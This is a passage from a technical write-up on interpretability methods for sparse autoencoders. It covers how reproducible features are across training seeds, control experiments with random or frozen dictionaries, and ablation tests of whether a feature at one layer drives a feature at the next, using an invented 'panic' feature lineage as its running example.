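Control chains start from other features in the same SAEs, so they can't show how much a lineage depends on those particular SAEs. If the researcher in the invented example retrained the SAEs, the new layer 5 SAE might have no panic feature and instead divide the same content between a feature for sudden fear and one for collapsing markets.

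Training itself can create links between features when SAEs share starting weights, because an SAE's decoder directions start out random and may not move far. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a JumpReLU SAE through training. After 5% of the steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, the cosine similarities between the decoder directions and their starting directions still clustered near 0.8.

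Suppose the SAEs at layers 5 and 6 start from the same weights, and a feature in each keeps a cosine of 0.8 with the same starting direction $w$. Then

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,r, \qquad d' = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,r', \qquad d \cdot d' = 0.64 + 0.36\; r \cdot r' ,$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the parts that training added. Even if those parts are unrelated, the two features have a cosine of 0.64, while the best of 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B would reach about 0.08. Real features used as controls get the same boost and would expose the problem, but random directions would not. The effect is probably weaker in finished SAEs, because directions keep moving after the first tenth of training. In Gemma Scope, where every SAE shares a seed, features with the same index at neighbouring layers matched poorly. Still, giving each layer its own seed removes the doubt at no extra cost.

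### How many features return with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose found the 42% overlap in Pythia-160M between two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on 8 billion tokens. For SAEs with 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features passed the same strict rule, which requires encoder and decoder matching to agree.

Adding more seeds slowly reduced the share of features found in only one SAE. With nine SAEs on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. The curve that best fit this share levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique after many more runs.

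Larger dictionaries and TopK SAEs that allowed more active features per token had less overlap between seeds. Longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty (a cost on the total size of the activations) had more overlap than TopK SAEs. Overlap was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the layers between them, so a lineage that runs through the whole model is likely to be least reproducible at its ends.

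A feature with a clear description may not reappear in another SAE. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description predicted its firing with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on word fragments.

### A reappearance rate for each feature

Two runs can only say whether a feature came back once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. All of them saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

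$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j\; d_i \cdot d_j^{(k)} \ge 0.7\Bigr\}.$$

The average was about 0.75. This is not directly comparable with the 42% in Pythia, because the models and SAEs differ and this rule ignores the encoder. The study calls a feature stable if it returns in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. By its two sets of figures for this setting, 45–52% of features were stable and 8–10% unstable. Other settings gave very different shares:

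| Model and layer | Features in SAE | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 16,384 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 16,384 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 16,384 | 6.2% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 65,536 | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 16,384 | 0.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 2.0% | 50.9% |

The effect of dictionary size is less regular here than in Paulo and Belrose's results. At layer 4 of GPT-2, for example, quadrupling the dictionary cut the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8%. The effect of sparsity does match theirs. Increasing the number of active features from 32 to 80 at layer 7 raised the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. Plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained less variance. Training TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share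 levelled off at about 8%.

Unstable features mostly respond to spelling. Their descriptions mention patterns such as words that begin with "Tro", and 39% contain the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Removing a set of stable features from the reconstruction also hurt next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio to offset the lower firing rate of unstable features.

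Gerasimov and colleagues also trained 21 SAEs at each layer of GPT-2 and looked for matches at the next layer, again with a cosine cutoff of 0.7. Stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match. This is encouraging for lineages because it suggests long chains tend to consist of features that would return after retraining. Part of the gap may come from firing rate, since stable features at layer 7 fire more than twice as often as unstable ones. The comparison also checks only whether a feature has some match at the next layer. If the later layer has several close candidates, two features could each return in every run while the link between them changed.

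### Data and training recipe

Reproducibility also depends on how much text the SAE sees. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched their features to those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE type | Tokens | Encoder and decoder pick the same partner | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
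|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well as the full SAE, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features have stopped changing. Retraining a lineage's SAEs on a tenth of the original data would therefore make the lineage look less reproducible than it is.

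The study varied the data but probably kept the starting weights fixed. In two of its three example pairs, the matched features had the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. The high agreement on partners after only 5 million tokens may therefore be partly due to shared starting weights. Retraining with new seeds could give lower figures.

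A small change to the training loss can matter as much as the data. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and compared three seeds. The share of live features that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAE they examined most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. That makes roughly 600 shared features with the penalty and at most about 330 without it, a much smaller increase than the one in percentages. Whether a lineage that returns in a third of retrained SAEs is unusually robust could therefore depend on the training recipe.

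### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Retraining tests whether a feature would come back. Korznikov and colleagues tested how good an SAE can look when training restricts what some of its parts can learn. Their main tests used SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with three restricted versions of each. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but the cosine with the starting direction must stay at least 0.8. A frozen encoder keeps its random rows, so training can change only how easily each feature reaches its threshold and what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

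The restricted SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones on several standard tests. Their headline score was 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, which measures how well a language model can predict a feature's firing from a written description. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which measures how well a single feature can be used to detect a concept such as positive sentiment. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which measures how well swapping feature values changes one fact about a city while leaving others alone.

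These comparisons use different restricted SAEs. The breakdown for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features per token shows that no single version did well on everything:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

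Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because training can still move its directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value has a free component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$, so it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its start. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. The frozen encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

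The results still weaken the case for a lineage supported mainly by the sensible descriptions of its features. If the decoders at all layers were frozen to the same random directions, every feature would have a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with the feature of the same index at the next layer. Many features would probably also have readable descriptions, because the encoders can still learn when to fire. The result would be thousands of unbroken, readable chains whose directions were not learned in training.

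Frozen random encoders could serve as a control for activation correlation. If every layer's SAE has the same random encoder rows, the correlation between feature $i$ at one layer and feature $i$ at the next measures how much persistence the residual stream provides without learned features. A researcher can run the lineage search on these SAEs and compare the results with the panic lineage.

### Structure that comes from the text alone

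A frozen SAE is still applied to a trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary TopK SAEs on models with random weights. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in several ways. One version was the model before any training. In another, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in a third they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings.

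In many settings, features from the random models had interpretability scores similar to those from the trained model, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The interpretable features in random models therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent embedding.

Heap and colleagues offer a simple reason why random layers might preserve such structure. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

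$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The activations $z$ are the same and only the directions have changed. SAEs trained on either side of $W$ could both find $z$, and matching features by activation correlation would then link them perfectly across an untrained layer. Real layers are not linear, but the researchers' toy experiments suggest that random nonlinear layers also keep sparse structure and may even increase it.

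In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, while most features in the random models fired on only one or a few tokens at every depth. We should therefore expect to find a lineage for the word "panic" even in an untrained model. A lineage that distinguishes "bank panic" from "don't panic", or that fires on several words for fear, is harder to get from embeddings alone, although random attention also mixes in some context.

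A researcher can measure this by training SAEs on a randomised copy of the model and running the same lineage search on it. The copy should keep the trained embeddings and the scale of the trained weights, because that scale affects how much each layer changes the stream. If chains for single words are as long and strong in the copy as in the trained model, the panic lineage is weak evidence of what the model learned.

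Retraining SAEs with different seeds can help distinguish a trained model from an untrained one when description scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, feature descriptions could still score highly, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while these SAEs had only 16,384 features. If every token's direction is about equally useful, SAEs trained with different seeds may represent different selections or groupings of tokens.

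### Rebuilding a lineage from scratch

These results suggest the following procedure for a panic lineage that runs from layer 5 to layer 11.

1. Train ten new SAEs at each of the seven layers, with the original recipe and amount of data and a different seed for every SAE. Group them into ten sets with one SAE per layer.
2. In each set, look for the counterpart of the original panic feature at layer 5. If none reaches the cutoff, record a failure for that set.
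3. From that counterpart, run the full search up to layer 11 with the original cutoffs. Do not use the old partners at layers 6 to 11 to guide the search.
4. Compare the new chain with the old one layer by layer. The lineage returns only if the new feature at every layer matches the old feature at that layer.
5. Do the same for the matched control lineages, and compare how often they return.

Decoder cosine is more trustworthy for comparing old and new features within a layer, where the coordinates don't change, than for comparing features between layers. It should still be paired with a check that the features fire on the same text.

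Step 3 matters because looking up the old features in the new SAEs would be too lenient a test. Finding counterparts for all seven would show that the features are reproducible, but a fresh search might not link those counterparts to each other. It might go from panic to alarm at layer 8 and continue along a different but equally strong chain. The new SAEs would then contain a lineage, but not the one the researcher reported.

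A full return is a strict test because all seven features must come back. If each came back independently with probability 0.75, all seven would do so in only 13% of sets. With probability 0.95, they would do so in 70%. Reporting the return rate of each link as well as the whole chain shows whether one weak layer is responsible for a low rate of full returns.

Suppose the panic lineage returns in eight of ten sets. The 95% interval for its true return rate runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, so ten sets can separate a robust lineage from a fluke but not from a moderately reliable one. If control lineages that also reached layer 11 return in three sets on average, the panic lineage is unusually reproducible, whereas if they return in eight, it is typical of this model and recipe, though still reproducible. Controls also guard against hubs, the few very common features where many chains end, because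 chains that reach them easily end at the same place again.

All ten sets should use the same text only if the aim is to measure the effect of the seed. Paulo and Belrose kept the data and its order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their figures leave out any variation due to the sample of text. Changing the text as well as the seed gives a stricter test.

### When the subspace returns but the feature does not

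When a feature doesn't reappear in a new SAE, the new SAE may still represent its content. Suppose the old panic direction $d$ lies in a three-dimensional subspace related to fear, and the new SAE covers that subspace with three directions at right angles to each other, each equally close to $d$. Each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt 3$, or about 0.58, with $d$, so none passes a cutoff of 0.7, but together they can reproduce $d$ exactly.

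Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this on a large scale. The subspace that best fit one SAE's unstable features captured another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own subspace did. The two sets of features therefore covered nearly the same part of the stream with different individual directions.

The researchers then built an artificial case with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but directions for the 20 in the plane recurred across seeds only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 features were real by construction, so a feature's failure to recur is stronger evidence that an SAE can't determine its direction than that the model doesn't use it. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

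For a single lineage, their result on real SAEs is rather coarse. The unstable features of GPT-2 have an effective rank of about 500 out of 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of 500 dimensions would capture 65% of a vector's squared length on average. A sharper test takes the few new directions closest to the old panic direction, say three, and measures

$$\lVert P\,d \rVert^2 ,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space they span. A value near 1 means that the new SAE covers the old direction with several features. The number of directions has to be fixed in advance and be the same for the controls, because adding more can only raise the score.

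If the panic direction passes this test at every layer but the feature itself repeatedly fails to reappear, the researcher should instead claim that a small region related to fear persists from layer 5 to layer 11, and that feature 4102 is one of several ways to describe part of it. The links between layers should then connect regions rather than single features. To test a link, the researcher can check whether activity in the region at layer 5 predicts activity in the region at layer 6 on new text.

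### The cost of retraining

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE, which had 73,728 features, on Gemma 2 2B's activations over 500 million tokens. At that rate, training ten seeds at seven layers would take 840 GPU-hours, and ten seeds at all 26 layers would take 3,120. Academic groups can often manage 840 GPU-hours. For a model a hundred times larger, with dictionaries to match, few groups outside the companies that train such models could run the experiment.

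Testing the starting feature first saves most of the compute when a lineage is fragile. Ten SAEs at layer 5 take 120 GPU-hours to train, and if the panic feature reappears in only one of them, there is little point in retraining the SAEs at the other six layers. Seeds that use the same text can share activations, so the language model needs to run only once for all of them.

A researcher can get more comparisons from a few seeds by pairing SAEs across layers in every combination. Training three SAEs at each of seven layers takes 21 SAEs and gives nine pairings for each link between layers. The nine results are not independent, because they reuse the same three SAEs on either side, but they can show whether a failure comes from one bad run. Using fewer seeds is a better way to save compute than cutting the training data, because the amount of data strongly affected reproducibility in the study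 by Ghosh and colleagues.

Another option is to use the compute to train better dictionaries before tracing. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They built a new SAE from these features and briefly trained it further, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. A lineage traced through such dictionaries would start from features that also appear with other seeds, but its links would still need testing.

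When even this takes too much compute, researchers can still trace features through published SAEs, but they should describe the result as a lineage in those SAEs. Retraining on a smaller model from the same family can show whether that kind of lineage tends to survive retraining, but not whether this particular lineage does.

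## Ablation: does the earlier feature drive the later one?

A lineage can score higher than its control chains and reappear after retraining even if none of its features affects the next one. Two features that respond independently to the word "panic" could reappear together as reliably as two that are causally connected. Ablation can distinguish these cases by removing the earlier feature's contribution and rerunning the rest of the model to see whether the later feature changes.

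### The procedure

For the link from feature 4102 at layer 5 to feature 11730 at layer 6, the steps are:

1. Run a passage through the model and record the residual stream $h$ after layer 5.
2. Encode $h$ with the layer-5 SAE, and record the reconstruction $\hat h$ and the error $h - \hat h$.
3. Set the activation of feature 4102 to zero, decode the remaining features and add the error back.
4. Run layer 6 on the altered stream.
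5. Encode the result with the layer-6 SAE and compare feature 11730 with its value in the original run.

Adding the error back matters because an SAE never rebuilds the stream perfectly. Without it, feature 11730 would also respond to the loss of everything the SAE had missed. With it, the altered stream is

$$(\hat h - z_i d_i) + (h - \hat h) = h - z_i d_i ,$$

so the only thing missing is the feature's own contribution.

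Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, use a different comparison to study how single features affect the output of Gemma 2 2B. They run the model once with the full reconstruction and once with the feature removed from it. Both runs leave out the reconstruction error, so the error can't explain the difference between them, but the later layers receive a residual stream that the model would not have produced.

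The result depends on whether a researcher removes the panic feature at one token or at every token. If it is removed at only one, attention in layer 6 can still copy the signal from an earlier "panic" in the passage. Removing it at every token prevents this, but the measured effect then includes changes that come from other tokens.

The measured effect also depends on what counts as a response. Suppose feature 11730 fires when its score exceeds 3. If an ablation lowers the score from 9 to 4, the feature still fires, but a smaller drop from 4 to 2.5 switches it off. Recording the score as well as the activation avoids mistaking the second case for the larger effect.

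The later feature is a better outcome to measure than the model's prediction, because a feature can affect the next layer without changing the predicted word much. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example from Pythia-70M. Earlier researchers had traced which features affect the prediction of the next item in a numbered list and found a layer-3 succession feature with no apparent inputs. Mueller instead traced the causes of that feature's own activation and found a chain from layer-0 features for particular numbers, through layer-1 features for sequences of numbers, to layer-2 features for increasing sequences.

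### Ablating matched features in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

In 2024 Balcells and colleagues used this procedure to check their four firing measures on GPT-2 small. They divided each measure's scores into ten bands and sampled ten feature pairs from every band at each of the 11 steps between layers, for a total of 1,100 pairs per measure. The average effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one rose with similarity for all four measures, though least clearly for Jaccard. The researchers call the measures "at least weak indicators" of the causal effect.

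Some of the weakness may come from how they measured the effect. They recorded the absolute change in the later feature's activation without rescaling it, so a feature with large activations could show a bigger effect than one with small activations that the ablation switched off completely. The absolute value also treats increases and decreases alike, although only a decrease suggests that the earlier feature drives the later one. The top band for Pearson correlation, from 0.9 to 1, also mixes pairs above and below the 0.95 cutoff for features that are "passed on".

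Laptev and colleagues tested cosine matches in Gemma 2 2B. They took 35 web texts, picked five random tokens from each and sampled up to 25 active features per token at layers 6, 12 and 18, for a total of 13,106 features. They then looked for each feature's predecessors in the previous stream, the MLP output and the attention output, using four rules:

- the single best cosine match
- the five best matches together
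- the partner under one-to-one matching
- a random pick from the five best

If a predecessor was active at a token, they subtracted its contribution there. They recorded how often the target feature stopped firing and how far its activation fell.

Removing the randomly picked feature switched off the target much less often than removing the best match did. Removing five predecessors from the MLP or attention output worked about as well as removing one. The two rules differed mainly when a predecessor in the residual stream and one in the MLP or attention output were both active. In most of those cases, the target stopped firing only after the researchers removed every active predecessor. In many cases, the target was about as likely to keep firing as to stop when no active predecessor was left, which suggests that cosine matching missed some of its causes.

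They also scaled down the predecessors' contributions instead of removing them, and the target's activation fell nonlinearly. They take this as a sign that information still reaches the target by other routes, but JumpReLU's abrupt cutoff could produce the same pattern.

After the researchers ablated an MLP feature, the target sometimes gained an active predecessor in the attention output of the same layer. Attention runs before the MLP, so the ablation can't have caused this change. The researchers treat these cases as sporadic, but they give an idea of the noise in the results. Counting such impossible effects would be a simple check on any ablation code.

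### Triples of features in Pythia-160M

In September 2026 Droste and colleagues reported a much larger set of ablations. They looked for triples in which a stream feature $s$ after layer 7 and a feature $u$ of layer 8's MLP output together predict a stream feature $t$ after layer 8. They trained their own TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 33,024 features and 100 active per token.

They collected candidates from 20 million tokens, keeping the 64 most active features at each token. Testing every combination was impossible, so at each token they favoured triples in which $s$ and $u$ were strongly active and the MLP changed $t$ a lot. They measured that change by encoding the stream with and without the MLP's output. This gave about 199 million triples, and removing those with too little support left 262,735.

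The ablation used 4 million tokens. Wherever $s$ and $u$ both fired, the researchers subtracted $u$'s contribution from the MLP output and encoded the altered stream again. They measured the effect as

$$A = \frac{E[t \mid s,u] - E[\tilde t \mid s,u]}{\text{sd}(t)} ,$$

where $\tilde t$ is the target's activation after the ablation. An effect of at least 2 in either direction counted as strong. They repeated the analysis on layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B with published SAEs, but to save time they ablated only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples there.

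| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 and 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 and 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate triples | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 (14.5%) | 12,139 (40.5%) |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 33,550 (88.0%) | 6,506 (53.6%) |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 23,677 (62.1%) | 2,291 (18.9%) |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder direction with those of $s$ and $u$. The percentages in the last two rows are shares of the strong effects.

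A "strong" effect can be a small change in a feature's activation. An average feature in these Pythia SAEs fires on 0.3% of tokens. If it always fires at the same strength, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 5.5% of that strength, because nearly all its values are zero. An effect of 2 standard deviations then means that its activation changed by 11%. For a rarer feature, an even smaller change would produce the same effect size.

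The triples also overlap. The same MLP feature and target can appear with many stream features, so the 38,125 strong triples may come from far fewer pairs of $u$ and $t$.

### What the triples say about decoder cosine

Ablation was more likely to have a strong effect when the MLP feature and the target had a high cosine. In Pythia, the effect was strong in 2,254 of the 3,211 triples with a cosine of at least 0.7 (70.2%), compared with 14.5% of all triples. With a cutoff of 0.5, the figure was 66.2%.

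But few triples have such a high cosine, so a search based on it misses most of the strong effects. The 88.0% doesn't by itself show that cosine predicts effects poorly. Only 1.2% of all candidate triples had an MLP-to-target cosine of 0.7 or more, so most of the strong ones would fall below that level even if cosine predicted effects fairly well.

The design also helps explain how a strong effect can go with a low cosine. The MLP's output simply joins the stream at the end of the layer, and nothing runs between the ablation and the measurement. Removing $u$ therefore lowers the target's score by exactly

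$$z_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u),$$

where $e_t$ is the target's encoder row. Decoder cosine replaces $e_t$ with the target's decoder direction, which can point somewhere quite different. (The ablation can also change which features make it into the top 100.) The product $e_t \cdot d_u$ is as cheap to compute as a cosine and would probably find many more of the strong effects, but Droste and colleagues didn't include it as a baseline.

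The main limitation for feature tracing is that this test ablates the MLP feature and leaves the earlier stream feature in place. Suppose a panic feature passes from layer 7 to layer 8 and the MLP doesn't change it. Removing the MLP's output then has no effect on the feature, so the test doesn't support it as a candidate. The selection favours targets that the MLP changes, whose directions we would least expect to match across the layer. The 88.0% therefore applies to transformed features and doesn't measure how well cosine similarity tracks features that persist.

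A smaller experiment did ablate the stream feature, but measured the effect on the MLP feature, not on the target. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of $s$ and $u$, 91.9% showed a strong effect, and the median was 40.6. A feature that fires at constant strength on one token in 1,650 would reach 40.6 if the ablation removed it completely. Earlier features can therefore affect what the MLP writes, at least among the highest-ranked pairs, but the experiment included no random pairs for comparison.

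To test persistence, a researcher would have to ablate $s$, measure the effect on $t$, and compare the effects for pairs with high and low cosine similarity. To show that $s$ and $u$ act jointly, as the triples suggest, the researcher would have to ablate each one alone and then both together.

The Gemma results agree but are weaker. The shares in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because the Gemma test covered only the top-ranked triples. Cosine also did better there. Choosing 30,000 triples by MLP-to-target cosine recovered 68.2% of the strong effects. Choosing them by stream-to-target cosine recovered 13.8%, hardly more than the 13.0% expected from picking 30,000 of the 231,198 candidates at random.

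### How a real cause can show no effect

The simplest reason for an ablation to have no effect is that the earlier feature was silent, so there was nothing to subtract. Bal therefore reports each ablation effect together with how often the feature fired. In the toy network's pairs of opposite features, ablating the silent matches had exactly zero effect, but forcing the same SAE features to a fixed value changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs.

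Mueller recommends both removing a feature where it is active and adding it where it isn't. Bal's result shows why the second intervention isn't enough by itself. Adding a feature shows that the model would respond to it, but not that the feature ever carries that signal in ordinary text.

Redundancy is harder to detect. If layer 5 has two panic features and either is enough to make feature 11730 fire, removing one may appear to do nothing. Balcells and colleagues name this as a limitation of their test, which ablated one feature at a time. The problem is often less severe because contributions to a score add up. If each panic feature contributes 4 to a total score of 8 and the threshold is 3, removing one halves the score, but feature 11730 still fires. Mueller likewise notes that effects in neural networks are usually additive, so each cause makes a measurable difference.

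*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows that single and joint ablations can give different impressions of how much features matter. It tested layer 9 features that favour particular names, using sentences in which GPT-2 must choose between two people's names. Removing one feature cut the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits when the feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing fifteen features together lowered the average preference only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still got 98.4% of prompts right. Other features must therefore carry much of the same information, although the small drop may partly reflect prompts whose correct name is not favoured by any of the fifteen features.

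Later parts of the model can also compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) on ordinary text, and described the repair as imperfect and noisy.

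Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair after an ablation comes from components that were already active, not from ones that switch on in response. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect. Many later components already counteract those neurons in the intact model, and removing the neurons' signal weakens this opposition. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to how much of the signal the researchers removed, and 52 of those counteracted the neurons in this way.

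Their account also shows that setting an activation to zero can be a bigger intervention than it seems. They place it on a scale $\lambda$ where +1 is the normal value and −1 is the value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta} .$$

Here $v$ is the imposed value, $m$ the average of the two natural values, and $\Delta$ the opposite value minus the normal one. For a neuron with an activation of 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, zero lies at $\lambda = -5$, far outside the natural range. For an SAE feature that is 10 in one passage and 0 in a matching one, zero lies at $\lambda = -1$. Zero is therefore a more natural value for SAE features than for neurons. Setting a feature to zero can still create a residual stream that never occurs in practice, such as one with the word "panic" but no panic signal. Reducing the feature to 75%,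 50% and 25% of its strength before removing it shows whether the later feature responds smoothly.

For two adjacent layers, a researcher can measure compensation by splitting the change in the later feature's score:

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = -\,z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i) \;+\; e_j \cdot (\Delta a + \Delta m) .$$

The first term is the direct effect, and the second comes from changes in the layer's attention and MLP outputs. If the direct effect is −6 but the score falls by only 2, changes in the layer's outputs restored 4.

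Identifying the components that did this requires a second ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main attention heads for a task and then looks for backups. In GPT-2 small, a known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time. When the paper instead removed random heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was 43%, slightly worse than chance. The same idea would work for features. After ablating feature 4102, a researcher could ablate other layer-5 features one by one and see which now affect feature 11730 more than before.

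### How an unrelated direction can show a large effect

The first term in the split above also creates the opposite problem. Suppose feature 4102 has an activation of 10 and $e_j \cdot d_i = 0.6$. Ablating it lowers the score of feature 11730 by 6 before layer 6 has computed anything. Subtracting any other vector with the same length and the same dot product with $e_j$ would also lower the score by 6, even if the model never uses that vector's direction.

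A high decoder cosine often comes with a high value of $e_j \cdot d_i$, so an ablation effect partly reflects the same similarity that suggested the link. This overlap may explain some of Laptev and colleagues' result, since the best match is by definition at least as close to the target as the other four. It also weakens the 70.2% from Pythia as independent evidence for cosine.

Ablating one feature can also noticeably affect many later ones. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated 4,065 features at layer 5 of a model of gene activity in single cells and measured every SAE feature at layers 6, 11 and 17. Each ablation significantly affected 343 later features on average, and only eight of the ablated features affected none.

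*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) counts an effect as significant only if it exceeds half a standard deviation and goes in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. The exhaustive study used 20 cells, so a change equally likely to go up or down in each cell would meet the direction requirement about 4% of the time. So if ablating feature 4102 weakens feature 11730, it matters how many other layer-6 features weaken just as much.

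### Controls for an ablation

One control ablates other real features from layer 5 on the tokens under test and measures feature 11730 each time. These features should match 4102 on the properties described earlier and fire on the same tokens with similar strength. A random feature with the same firing rate as the panic feature will almost never fire on the word "panic", and ablating an inactive feature has no effect, so even a weak link would look strong by comparison. Some of the control features may also be causes of 11730, so the comparison shows whether 4102 affects it more than they do.

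Hoang and colleagues used a similar control for groups of features in Gemma 2 2B that were active throughout certain tasks. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to random words and the model had to give the right label. Removing nine TopK features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random features with similar firing rates and strengths left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 such sets. On a copying task with a ReLU SAE, the difference was much smaller, with accuracy at 95.7% after removing the task's features and 98.3% after removing the controls. Without the controls, general damage from removing nine active features could have explained the first result. The same design would work with feature 11730's score in place of accuracy.

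The other control uses artificial directions with the same size and the same cosine to the target. The cosine with the later feature's encoder row matters most, because it sets the direct effect, but it is easy to match the decoder direction as well. Let $P$ project onto the plane that contains both, and let $r$ be a random unit vector at right angles to that plane. Then

$$v = P d_i + \lVert d_i - P d_i\rVert\, r$$

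has length one and the same cosine as $d_i$ with both of the target's directions. The researcher subtracts $z_i v$ in place of $z_i d_i$ and repeats this for many draws of $r$. It is better to draw $r$ with the covariance of the model's activations, because a layer may hardly respond to a direction that it never encounters.

Suppose ablating the panic feature (4102) lowers the score of feature 11730 by 6.3 on average, with a direct effect of 6.0. The largest drop from 200 matched features is 3.1, and 200 artificial directions give drops between 5.6 and 6.2. The panic feature's drop is larger than any in either set, so by the formula for control chains each comparison has a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. But it exceeds the largest matched-feature drop by 3.2 and the largest artificial-direction drop by only 0.1. The panic feature therefore contributes far more to feature 11730 than similar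 features do, and nearly all of its effect follows from the direction it writes, with layer 6 adding very little.

Ablating a feature that passes through unchanged should have about the same effect as ablating an artificial direction, so finding similar effects doesn't refute such a link. But the ablation then adds little to what we already knew from the weights, and the evidence for the link has to come from the features' agreement on new text and from the source of the later score. A clearly larger effect than the artificial ones would mean that layer 6 was strengthening the panic signal in particular, and a clearly smaller one would mean that the layer was compensating for the signal's loss.

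### From single links to a chain

Even if ablation confirms every link in a chain of features, the first feature may not affect the last. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who ducks to avoid a rolling boulder. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

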